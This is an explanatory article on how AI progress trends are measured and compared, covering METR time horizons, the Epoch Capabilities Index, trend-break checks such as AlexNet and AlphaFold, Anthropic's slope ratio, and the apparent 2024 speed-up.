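The update raised METR's estimate of growth for models since 2023 from 4.6 to 6.9 times a year, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. It led a commentator to write that AI progress had become much faster than the old estimate suggested. *METR Time Horizons* called the higher speed the most relevant news in the release. METR thinks the new set of tasks is better overall, but says the mix of difficulty is probably slightly different because it had no strict rule for choosing them. Both figures may be correct for their own tasks.

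METR (2026) describes a second revision, which changed no tasks. Until 3 March 2026, METR's formula for fitting a model's success curve penalized steepness, which made the fitted curves slightly too shallow. A strong model succeeds at most of METR's tasks, so its curve crosses 50% near the longest ones, where there are few results. A shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length, which made the horizon too long for these models. For weak models, the error tended to make the horizon too short.

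Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, so if the first model in a two-year series stays the same and the last loses 20%, the doubling time rises from 131 days to about 139. The change is modest, but it goes in the opposite direction to the January revision, and a chart that mixes values from before and after March could show a slowdown that never happened.

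The newest values can depend heavily on which tasks are included. When METR left out the tasks that anyone can read online, about 15% of the set, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Leaked answers are one possible explanation, though Anthropic told METR it had not trained on any of these tasks, and METR thought the high scores were legitimate. Almost all of the difference came from a few machine learning tasks that involve making something run better or faster, which Opus 4.6 is generally good at.

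Easy tasks can also affect estimates for long tasks. METR took Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on a task shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record was now strictly better. With no failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve could drop more steeply at the hard end. The horizon estimate is meant to reflect performance on long tasks, but it also depends on how many very short tasks are in the set and how often the model fails them.

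METR changed the tasks again in its next update, which Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, some of the new tasks test judgment. In one, models designed evaluations of AI systems, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models have improved fastest on tasks that a computer can check, so they will probably look less capable on a set with more judgment tasks.

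### Running old models on new tasks

The most direct way to continue a series after the benchmark changes is to run the old models on the new tasks. All the scores then come from the same test, and the scores from the old benchmark can be discarded.

METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for Time Horizon 1.1. Some of the other 19 were no longer publicly available, and others, including GPT-2 and GPT-3, would have needed major changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR also skipped models that had been far behind the best when they came out, since these would hardly affect the trend.

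METR kept the old values for the three earliest models on the trend line, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and joined them to the new ones, so the unchanged doubling time since 2019 is less reassuring than it looks. If the new tasks would have shortened GPT-3.5's horizon as much as they shortened the first GPT-4's, the joined series understates the step between those two models.

Economists who replace the basket of goods in a price index often solve this by linking, which means measuring one period with both baskets and multiplying the old series by the ratio of the new value to the old. Linking works well if everything changes by the same factor, but METR's overlapping models changed by different factors. The new value was 0.65 times the old one for the first GPT-4, 1.07 times for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1.55 times for GPT-5. Linking at GPT-5 instead of GPT-4 would make all the earlier horizons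 2.4 times as long. The models closest in time to the join are probably the best guide, but there is no single correct ratio.

Time horizons offer another way to compare different tasks, by how long each takes a person. This assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested the assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, using a flexible curve instead of a straight line. Difficulty barely changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly outside that range.

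By Fithian's estimate, raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. On METR's newer tasks, the best models passed through that easier range between GPT-4, at 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes. Their horizon would have grown unusually fast during that time even if their ability had improved at a constant rate.

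### Estimating a common scale

When nobody can rerun the old models, a statistical model can connect benchmarks through the systems that took more than one of them. This is how the ECI works. Its basic formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

As before, C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. The logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. The formula has no term for time, so any trend in C over the years comes from the scores, not from an assumption about progress.

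This example uses two invented benchmarks, an old easy one and a new hard one, and four models released a year apart. The first model has a score only on the old benchmark, and the last has a score only on the new one.

| Model | Score on old benchmark | Score on new benchmark | Estimated C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73.1% | not tested | 1 |
| Q | 88.1% | 11.9% | 2 |
| R | 95.3% | 50.0% | 3 |
| S | not tested | 88.1% | 4 |

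The scale needs a fixed zero point and unit, because the predicted scores stay the same if we add the same number to every C and D, or stretch the scale and shrink every α to match. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. If we do the same with the old benchmark here, its scores give the capabilities of the first three models. A score of 73.1% means C = 1, 88.1% means C = 2 and 95.3% means C = 3.

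Models Q and R connect the two tests. R scored 50% on the new benchmark, so the benchmark's difficulty must equal R's capability, which is 3. Q's capability is one unit lower, and it scored 11.9%. Since σ(−2) is 11.9%, α must be 2. S scored 88.1%, which is σ(2), so 2 × (C − 3) = 2 and S's capability, C, is 4.

P and S have no benchmark in common, but we can now say they are three units apart and that capability rose by one unit a year. Separately, the two benchmarks would have given very different impressions. Gains on the old one fell from 15 points to 7, while scores on the new one rose by 38 points in each of its two years.

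The real calculation has no exact solution, so a computer searches for the values that minimize the squared errors. In the original version, Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They found that benchmarks had become harder over time while models had become more capable.

### What the common scale assumes

The formula lets benchmarks differ in difficulty and slope but assumes they all share one curve shape, the assumption Lewis objects to. The original version also assumed that every score could range from 0 to 100%, because it lacked the terms for guessing and flawed questions that the published index includes. Random guessing earns 25% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so a model with no relevant ability would seem to have some.

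Describing each model by one number is also a simplification. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. If most results on a new coding benchmark came from Claude models, the formula would underestimate the benchmark's difficulty, and therefore the ability of other companies' models tested on it.

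The index also depends on which benchmarks it includes and how they are divided. Splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves and entering both makes its questions count about twice as much. To test how much the selection matters, the researchers repeatedly removed random benchmarks and recalculated the rate of progress. In 95% of 100 trials, the rate was between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. That's reasonably stable, though the trials only tested removing benchmarks from a collection that Epoch AI had already chosen.

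They also compared benchmarks that AI companies report publicly with ones they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is about a fifth of a year's progress. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and such a bias would steepen the trend only if it grew over time.

### Sparse overlap

A common scale is only as reliable as the results that link its benchmarks. Ho and colleagues had about a fifth of the 6,802 scores needed for a complete table of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The gaps aren't random, because testers seldom run new models on old benchmarks or old models on new ones.

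The invented example shows how much one score can change the curve when the connection between benchmarks is thin. Suppose model R had scored 97.3% on the old benchmark instead of 95.3%, a difference of 10 questions out of 500. Near the ceiling, small differences in score mean large differences in capability, so R's estimate rises from 3.0 to 3.6. The new benchmark's difficulty rises with it, its slope falls to 1.3, and S's estimate rises from 4.0 to 5.2, although S never took the old test. The yearly gains, which had been steady, are now 1.0, 1.6 and 1.6.

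Such errors are less likely when more models connect the two tests, especially models that score in the middle range of both. Ho and colleagues therefore left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. When they loosened this rule, the overall results were similar, but more models had estimates that looked far too high or too low.

Sparse data make the estimates less reliable at both ends of the timeline. Few models from 2019 to 2022 had taken several of the same tests, and when the researchers added results from those years, the estimated speed fell from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. Some of that drop may reflect a real difference between the periods, but the early estimates are too uncertain to say how much. At the recent end, most models score close to zero on the newest benchmarks, where large differences in capability barely change the score. The researchers think this makes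 those benchmarks look harder than they are. As better models take them, their estimated difficulties can fall, and the estimated capabilities of models already on the chart will shift too.

Using several overlapping benchmarks is still better than following one until it saturates and then switching to another. If the slope changes, readers can leave out the newest tests and see whether the change disappears. This is one of the checks needed for the apparent speed-up in 2024.

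## How is a new result checked against the earlier trend?

When a new system beats the record by a wide margin, some of that margin is progress that the old pace would have produced anyway. To find out how much, an analyst compares the new score with the earlier trend, which is the line fitted only to results from before the one being judged. The check has four steps:

1. Choose a scale, such as accuracy or the logarithm of the error rate.
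2. Fit the trend without the new result.
3. Extend the trend to the new result's date, with an error range.
4. Convert the gap into years of earlier progress.

The last step is a division:

excess in years = (new score − predicted score) / earlier gain per year

Suppose the best scores on a benchmark were 40, 44, 48 and 52 in four successive years, and the next year's best is 66. The earlier trend rises by 4 points a year and predicts 56. The new score is 10 points higher, or 2.5 years ahead of the trend.

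### Why the new result has to stay out of the fit

Fitting a single line to all five scores makes the new result look much less surprising. That line rises by 6 points a year and reaches 62 in the last year, so the new score is only 4 points above it, or two-thirds of a year at the new slope. Including the new score in the fit raises the line's value in the last year, which shrinks the gap. It also makes the line steeper, so each point of the gap corresponds to less time.

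The effect is strongest when there are few earlier results, and the forecast is also least certain then. If scores miss the true trend by independent errors with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the forecast gap is

σ √(1 + 1/n + (t − t̄)² / Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²)

Here n is the number of earlier results, tᵢ are their dates, t̄ is the average date, and t is the date of the new result. The 1 accounts for the new score's own error. The other two terms come from uncertainty about the height and slope of the line.

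| Earlier yearly results | Standard error of the gap, one year ahead | Share of the gap left after refitting through the new result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.4σ | 17% |
| 3 | 1.8σ | 30% |
| 5 | 1.4σ | 48% |
| 10 | 1.2σ | 68% |

With two earlier results, refitting hides five-sixths of the gap. Even with ten, it hides about a third.

### AlexNet

AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet contest, is often cited as a result that broke a trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* checks whether it did, as part of a study of sudden jumps in technology. There were only two earlier contests, and their winners had error rates of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%.

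A line through two points passes exactly through the second one, so the excess simplifies to

excess in years = (gain in 2012 / gain in 2011) − 1

The formula subtracts 1 because the trend already predicts one year of progress. One of the three scales AI Impacts used was the inverse of the error rate, which is the average number of photographs a program processes per mistake.

| Scale | Gain in 2011 | Gain in 2012 | Ratio | Excess in years |
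|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error, percentage points | 2.4 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| Halvings of the error | 0.13 | 0.65 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| Photographs per mistake | 0.33 | 2.22 | 6.7 | 5.7 |

AI Impacts reports these as 3, 4 and 6 years, all less than the ten years it counts as a large discontinuity. It considers the last two scales more plausible than the first, for much the same reason that Constantin switched to the logarithm of the error. But it also says that two contests are too few to determine the shape of the earlier curve, and that it used a straight line for simplicity.

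The comparison is also very sensitive to the 2011 result, because that result is both the end point of the earlier gain and the starting point of AlexNet's jump. If the 2011 winner had done slightly worse, the earlier gain would have been smaller and AlexNet's jump larger.

| Winner's error in 2011 | Excess on raw error | Excess on halvings | Excess on photographs per mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.8% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years | 3.2 years |
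| 25.8% (actual) | 2.9 years | 4.1 years | 5.7 years |
| 26.8% | 6.4 years | 8.6 years | 11.8 years |

A difference of one point is small when the result depends on which teams enter and how far they get by the deadline. On the last scale, one point would have pushed AlexNet past ten years.

It's safer to say that AlexNet beat the earlier trend than to say by how many years. The trend in raw error predicted 23.4% for 2012, and AlexNet's error was 7 points lower. If winners typically miss the trend by one point, that gap is nearly three standard errors. The one point is a guess, because two results are too few to estimate how much winners vary around the trend. Converting the gap into years adds uncertainty, because it means dividing by the yearly gain of 2.4 points, which would have a standard error of 1.4 under the same assumption.

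Nobody could tell in 2012 whether AlexNet was a one-time jump or the start of a faster trend. From 2012 to 2016, the winning error fell by about 0.61 halvings a year, nearly five times the pace of 2011. AlexNet's gain of 0.65 halvings was therefore close to the average yearly gain over the next four years.

### AlphaFold at CASP13

Protein structure prediction had a longer record than ImageNet when it had its own surprising result. In the CASP contest, held every two years, research groups predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences, without access to the laboratory results. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, explain that a random model usually scores between 20 and 30, a model above about 50 has the right overall shape, and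 one above about 75 gets many atomic details right.

DeepMind first entered the CASP contest in 2018, at CASP13, and won with a program called AlphaFold. Its lead was widest in the free modelling category, where no known structure serves as a template. In *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who had also competed, compared the result with the earlier trend. He extended the average gain per contest from CASP10 in 2012 to CASP12 in 2016 forward to 2018, and found that AlphaFold had gained about 1.8 times the expected amount. The extra gain equals 0.8 contests of progress at the earlier rate, or about 1.6 years. The second-best group gained almost exactly the expected amount.

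AlQuraishi told readers to take this baseline with "a mountainful of salt" because it covers only a few contests. His description of the earlier results shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Scores were basically flat for about ten years before CASP10, barely rose at CASP11, and rose at CASP12 by about as much as AlphaFold gained at CASP13. The first and last rows below are rough because they are based on these remarks.

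| Baseline | AlphaFold's gain as a multiple of the usual gain |
|---|---|
| CASP12 only | about 1 |
| Average from 2012 to 2016 (AlQuraishi's choice) | 1.8 |
| Average from 2002 to 2016, assuming no gain before 2012 | about 6 |

AlphaFold's advance looks ordinary or extraordinary depending on how far back the baseline goes. A baseline covering only the flat decade would be even worse, because dividing by a yearly gain near zero would put the result hundreds of years ahead of the trend.

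He also worried that the proteins change at each contest and could have been easier in 2018. The organizers, Kryshtafovych and colleagues, found only very small differences in the average difficulty of the free modelling targets across the last three contests (CASP11 to CASP13), and the targets of 2016 and 2018 were about equally similar to known structures. This largely removes the worry for those three contests, but AlQuraishi's baseline starts one contest earlier.

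A third caveat was that GDT_TS only measures whether the overall shape is right. On GDT_HA, a stricter version that rewards fine detail, AlQuraishi still saw a good trend, but one much further from a solution. Neither score is a good measure of accuracy in the small region where a protein does its work, which is often what biologists need to know.

Luck probably doesn't explain the whole jump. The organizers' main chart plots the best prediction any group made for each protein, so lucky predictions could inflate it. But they also averaged the six best groups on each target and found a similar but somewhat smaller improvement. On a narrower task, predicting which parts of a protein touch each other, the best precision nearly doubled to 47% at CASP12 and rose to 70% at CASP13, with several groups close together. On that measure, the gain at CASP13 in 2018 was only slightly larger than the gain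 at CASP12.

AlQuraishi suggested a reason why AlphaFold made nearly two contests' worth of progress at once. One academic group had started predicting distances between parts of a protein but used a simple method to fold it, while another had a sophisticated folding method but still used the older contact predictions. The groups were competing and working largely in secret, so nobody had combined the two improvements. Without AlphaFold, he thought, the double gain might have appeared at CASP14.

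He also estimated that if the trend continued from AlphaFold's new level, the average free modelling score would reach about 85 after two more contests, in 2022, and one could then call the problem solved for the overall shape. He saw no real reason to expect this without new ideas, and pointed out that DeepMind's entry into the field was a one-time event.

At CASP14 in 2020, a redesigned program, AlphaFold 2, had a median score of 87 in free modelling and 92.4 over all targets. In one contest, it covered roughly the distance AlQuraishi had expected to take two, even though his forecast already took the 2018 jump into account. The comparison is inexact because he plotted averages rather than medians, and the proteins had changed again.

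### Forecasts made in advance

AI Impacts and AlQuraishi both chose their baselines after seeing the result. People are also more likely to run this kind of check on a result that already looks surprising, and with enough benchmarks, a few will show a jump by chance. A forecast published before the result avoids both problems.

Brundage made several forecasts for Atari games, using the best average and median human-normalized score that one learning method achieved. On this scale, a professional game tester scores 100%. In April 2016 he extended the existing scores along a straight line and along an exponential curve. In May he predicted that the median would be around 190 to 250% at the end of the year if progress was fairly predictable. He added new forecasts in January 2017, this time with probabilities, and graded them a year later.

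| Forecast | Stated confidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 190–250% at the end of 2016 | none | about 150%, or 250% with settings tuned to each game |
| Median of 300–500% at the end of 2017 | 80% | 434% |
| Median of 400–500% at the end of 2017 | 60% | 434% |
| Average of 1,500–4,000% at the end of 2017 | 60% | above 1,500% |

In early 2017, Brundage judged the first forecast about right, because two recent DeepMind papers lay roughly at the bottom and top of his range. But the outcome in the table, from his *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018), suggests the forecast succeeded only if the program can be tuned separately for each game. His definition of the 2017 forecasts excluded such tuning.

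Brundage counted all three 2017 forecasts as correct, with the large caveat that the 434% median came from Ape-X, which used far more computing power and game experience than earlier systems. Marc Bellemare, an Atari researcher whom Brundage consulted, thought all three forecasts would have failed if they had been limited to the same amount of computing. The best comparable median was 223%, from Rainbow. From a starting point of about 150%, Rainbow gained 73 points and Ape-X gained 284, so about three-quarters of the apparent progress in 2017 depended on a system with much greater resources. Ape-X also organized its learning differently, so hardware doesn't explain all of the difference.

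Brundage specified the date, the scale and the range, but not how much computing a result could use. That omission affects the verdict on his forecasting as a whole. His Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the forecast came true, 0 if not), was 0.22 over 12 forecasts. A perfect score is 0, and giving every forecast a 50% chance earns 0.25. If the three Atari forecasts had failed, as Bellemare's comparison implies, his score would have been 0.31, worse than always guessing 50%.

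The range from 300 to 500% was also wide enough to include both steady linear progress and a moderate exponential, which made it a reasonable forecast but a weak test of which curve was right. The narrower range, which he chose because he suspected exponential growth, came true too. But the same Ape-X result confirmed both forecasts, so they don't count as two independent successes.

Brundage noticed that his forecasts based on measured trends had done better than those based on expert opinion or on how fashionable a research topic was. For example, he had given a 70% chance that a program would play the difficult game Montezuma's Revenge at a clearly superhuman level, partly because a few experts were optimistic, but no program did so reliably. Whenever he was wrong, he had overestimated progress, though he pointed out that some forecasts had no upper limit and could only be wrong in that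 direction.

### Anthropic's slope ratio

In 2026, Anthropic began to run a regular check of this type on its own models. Its results appear in system cards, documents that describe how a company tested a new model before release. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, Anthropic introduced a measure called the slope ratio:

slope ratio = slope after the breakpoint / slope before the breakpoint

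A ratio of 2 means scores rose twice as fast after the breakpoint. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI systems that dramatically speed up AI research, and the company looks for a sustained doubling of the pace that it can attribute to AI.

The slopes come from the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fits the same kind of statistical model to the scores of about 300 AI models on hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the AI models come from Epoch AI's public data, and most of the benchmarks are internal. Few benchmarks and models connect the public and internal scores, so AECI values aren't comparable with Epoch AI's. For the trend, Anthropic takes each model's highest-scoring configuration, keeps only the models that beat the company's previous record, and fits one line before the breakpoint and another after it.

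Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before the latest release, and found that the slope after the breakpoint was 1.86 to 4.3 times the slope before it. The lowest ratio came from the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis of the card, reports that the index rose by 15.5 points a year before that breakpoint and 28.8 points a year after it.

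All three ratios depend heavily on Mythos Preview's own score, which has large error bars because most of the benchmarks in the index are too easy for the model. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, because another reasonable selection could make the model look stronger or weaker. To test this, Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models, and it reports that the ratio stayed relatively stable. However, Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates for Epoch AI's public index put Mythos Preview on the existing trend.

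### Why the ratio depends on the breakpoint

Suppose a model is E years of earlier progress above the trend, and it comes out W years after the breakpoint. Scores have then risen by as much as the old pace would have achieved in W + E years, but in only W years. If the second line runs straight from the old trend at the breakpoint to the new score, the slope ratio is

(W + E) / W = 1 + E / W

In its system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic gave the figures needed to find E. The earlier trend, fitted to eight models up to Claude Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. Dividing 5.8 by 13.6 gives 0.43 years, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of the trend.

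| Time from breakpoint to Mythos Preview | Slope ratio |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 3.6 |
| 4 months | 2.3 |
| 8 months | 1.6 |
| 12 months | 1.4 |

Anthropic fits its lines through all the points, so these figures don't match its own exactly, but they show why its three ratios differ so much. The same five-month lead gives a ratio of 3.6 over the shortest window, two months, but only 1.4 over twelve months. The shortest window is also the most sensitive to error. If Mythos Preview's score were 3 points too high, correcting it would reduce the two-month ratio to 2.2, but the twelve-month ratio only to 1.2.

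The excess in months can be calculated from one new result, because it compares the new model with the old line and needs no second slope. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is more useful after several models have come out since the breakpoint, when the later slope no longer depends on a single result.

### Choosing the breakpoint after seeing the data

An analyst who looks at the plot before choosing a breakpoint tends to put it where the line seems to bend. Random errors also produce bends, and a standard significance test is valid only if the breakpoint was fixed in advance. If one test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, five independent tests have a 23% chance of producing at least one. Tests of neighbouring breakpoints share most of their data, so the real chance would be lower than 23% but still above 5%.

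Anthropic limited its freedom to choose breakpoints by using the three models before the latest release instead of picking dates by eye, and it reported the full range instead of only the 4.3. But it introduced the method in the same card as Mythos Preview, the model that seemed to break the trend, so readers can't know whether it would have used the same method and breakpoints if that model had been unremarkable. This would be less of a concern if Anthropic used the same rule in later cards. Epoch AI handles a related problem by using a statistical criterion that penalizes extra parameters to decide whether the data justify a breakpoint.

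Anthropic also ran what it calls a walk-forward analysis. For each earlier release date, it recalculated the whole index using only the data available then and checked whether the newest model at the time looked like a break in the trend. This is a good check because a method that finds a break at every release is only measuring the noise in the newest score. The card gives no numbers from the analysis, so outsiders can't tell how unusual Mythos Preview was by that standard.

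A slope ratio also doesn't show what caused a change in pace. Two of Anthropic's breakpoints could suggest that the pace had doubled, but Anthropic concluded that AI had not caused a doubling. In interviews, the people behind the main advances said they had made them without significant help from the AI models available at the time. Anthropic acknowledges that these interviews are its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. Its staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic expected the overall pace of progress to less than double, because new ideas also need computing power for large experiments.

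### What later models showed

In April, Anthropic said it didn't know whether the steeper slope would continue. Among the next models it checked, Claude Opus 4.7 was only about 1 point above the old trend, within the error range, and Opus 4.8 was also on the trend. But both models were weaker than Mythos Preview, so they couldn't set a new record and weren't included in the slope ratio.

Deciding which models should count is harder when scores are close. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported a score of 162.1, against 161.3 for Claude Mythos 5, which had come out in June. Anthropic called this nominally the highest score it had measured, but didn't count Opus 5 as advancing the record because the difference was far smaller than the error bars. That's a sensible way to avoid mistaking noise for progress. Epoch AI's rule ignores the size of the margin, so it would have added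 Opus 5 to the trend. The gain of 0.8 points in about six weeks was slower than the old pace and would probably have lowered the ratio.

By July, Anthropic was also fitting the earlier trend line only to models from before Mythos Preview and plotting newer models against it. Because the newer models didn't affect the line, readers could see how far each one was ahead of the earlier trend.

In the September card covering Claude Mythos 5.1, that model was above the old trend line by about the same margin as other recent Mythos models. Anthropic took this as evidence that Mythos Preview had shifted the line upward once and that progress had then continued at its former pace. In that edition of the index, Mythos 5 scored 159.5 and Mythos 5.1, released 12 weeks later, scored 162.0. That is a gain of about 11 points a year, close to the earlier rate of 13.6. The gain is weak evidence by itself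 because each score has an interval about 10 points wide, and recalculating the index had already lowered Mythos 5's score by nearly 2 points since July.

METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic has roughly doubled seems to conflict with this interpretation. But the public scores may fit both, because the case for a lasting speed-up depends on unreleased models, as thezvi noted. Future releases can help distinguish the two explanations. New record-setting models should stay about 6 points above the old AECI line if there was a one-time jump, but their lead should grow by another 13.6 points every year if the pace has doubled.

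## Did AI progress speed up in 2024?

In 2024, the record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon both began to rise faster. This change is easier to study than the later one measured by Anthropic's slope ratio, because analysts have about two years of results from after it, rather than a handful of recent models. But the estimated size of the 2024 change depends on a few early models, and the tests were changing along with the models.

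### A bend in April 2024

Epoch AI looked for a breakpoint in the ECI scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had set a record. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point, and kept the date with the smallest total squared error, 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, about 1.85 times as fast.

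A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI compared them using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes every extra parameter. The bent line scored 47.0 and the straight line 50.4, where lower is better. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, that gap makes the bent line nearly six times as likely as the straight one. That ratio is probably slightly too high, because Epoch AI chose the breakpoint after seeing the data. The bent line scored better in about 80% of 2,000 random resamplings of the records. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times.

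Only six records come from before the bend:

| Model | Released | ECI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3 to 109.5 |
| GLaM | December 2021 | 109.0 | 89.1 to 116.2 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | January 2022 | 110.0 | 93.9 to 127.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3 to 122.2 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6 to 132.7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.6 | 118.3 to 131.0 |

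The record score rose by almost 15 points in the first 14 weeks and then by only 8 in nearly two years. A line from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3 Opus rises by 4 points a year, so the later pace would look almost four times as fast by comparison. The three oldest models make the early period look faster, but their intervals are all more than 25 points wide. Epoch AI says its conclusions don't change substantially without the models from before 2023, so the bend in the trend probably doesn't depend on them, though its size might.

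Epoch AI found a 40% speed-up in METR's time horizons in October 2024, half a year later and about half as large. That date is also uncertain. When the trend is refitted thousands of times to METR's record-setting models, leaving out a random fifth of them each time, half of the estimated breakpoints fall between late February and early May 2024.

### Reasoning models and the months before them

The bend in the ECI comes five months before OpenAI released o1-mini and o1-preview, the first reasoning models. In an update with data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI replaced the breakpoint with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The best non-reasoning models improved by about 6 points a year and the best reasoning models by about 14. On the day o1-mini came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, equal to about nine months of progress at the non-reasoning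 rate.

The two lines mostly cover different periods. Epoch AI counts all but seven of the models up to GPT-4.5, from February 2025, as non-reasoning, and every later model as reasoning. The two types overlap for less than six months. During that overlap, in December 2024, Google's non-reasoning Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 135.2, and six days later OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 142.7. Their confidence intervals don't overlap, and the models are too close in date for a change of pace over time to explain the gap.

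The difference in slope is less certain, because the figure of 6 points a year depends heavily on GPT-4. The next record came almost a year later and was only 0.3 points higher. From then until GPT-4.5, non-reasoning models improved quickly. A least-squares line through Epoch AI's ten non-reasoning records rises by 6.4 points a year, or 10.8 if GPT-4 is excluded. The reasoning slope is 2.2 times the slope with GPT-4 but only 1.3 times the slope without it.

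There's no good reason to delete GPT-4, which was the best model for most of a year. Without it, the non-reasoning line covers only 12 months, and its slope has a standard error of about 2 points a year if scores typically miss the trend by 2 points. But the comparison shows that models without long reasoning were already improving faster during 2024, which fits a breakpoint in April better than one in September.

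Long reasoning may therefore be only part of the cause. Epoch AI acknowledges in its April 2026 report that the split is imperfect, because several changes came within a few months of each other. Developers let models use more computing power per answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by reward) and had models write out their reasoning. Some of these changes could have improved models before any model reasoned at length.

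After the change, the pace was steady for almost two years. In the September 2026 scores, the record rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 points a year from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. This looks more like a single speedup than continuing acceleration.

Epoch AI extended the reasoning line to the end of 2026. The line reaches 168 by mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of about 164 to 174. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, at the upper edge of that interval. However, the comparison across editions of the index is rough, and one high score isn't enough to establish a second speed-up.

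### Eight curves and the results they had to predict

A breakpoint is only one way for progress to accelerate. In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested eight curves on four measures:

- The first measure was the ECI, with a score for GPT-3.5 added to extend it back to 2022.
- The second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, from the newer set of tasks.
- The third was a mathematics index, which Epoch AI built from results on individual questions in several benchmarks, including FrontierMath and MATH Level 5.
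- The last was an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which models write code to solve unusual machine learning problems.

In the formulas below, y is the score, t is the time in years since the first observation, and the other letters are numbers to estimate.

| Curve | Formula | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Two independent lines | Constant for each type of model, with a possible jump between them |
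| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a breakpoint, whichever BIC prefers | Can change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p > 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b / (t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

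Curves with more parameters can fit old data more closely without predicting new data any better. Epoch AI therefore fitted each curve only to early results, measured how far it missed the later ones, then added one more result to the early group and repeated the test. The first forecasts for the ECI used data up to June 2024, and those for WeirdML V2 used data up to January 2025. Epoch AI chose in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the next six months. It also measured errors on the next result alone and over three, nine and twelve months.

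In a simplified version of one step, using the September 2026 scores, a forecaster at the end of 2024 has seven records, starting with GPT-4. The last two are from reasoning models. One forecast extends a line through all seven records, and the other uses only the last two.

| Next record | Actual score | Single line | Reasoning line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.6 | 139.1 | 149.2 |
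| o3, April 2025 | 147.1 | 139.5 | 150.2 |
| o3-pro, June 2025 | 147.5 | 140.8 | 153.7 |
| Root mean square error | | 6.7 | 4.8 |

The single line is too low every time, and the reasoning line, based on only two points, is too high every time. The reasoning line does better in this step, but that alone wouldn't prove much. Epoch AI repeated the exercise at many dates and compared the average errors.

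The accelerating curves predicted better than a single line on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. The reasoning split, which combined a one-time jump with a slope about two to three times as steep as before, did best across the three. But on each measure, several other accelerating curves did about as well, so Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

The choice among those curves makes little difference to how past scores are described but a large difference to forecasts. Suppose progress is now 14 points a year. If that pace stays constant, the score will be 42 points higher in three years. If the pace instead doubles every two years, the score will be about 74 points higher. Scores from a short period can fit both curves.

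This kind of test reduces the risk of fitting noise, but the analysts still chose the curves in hindsight. The reasoning split had an advantage because they knew by 2026 that reasoning models had succeeded. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have given those models a separate trend line.

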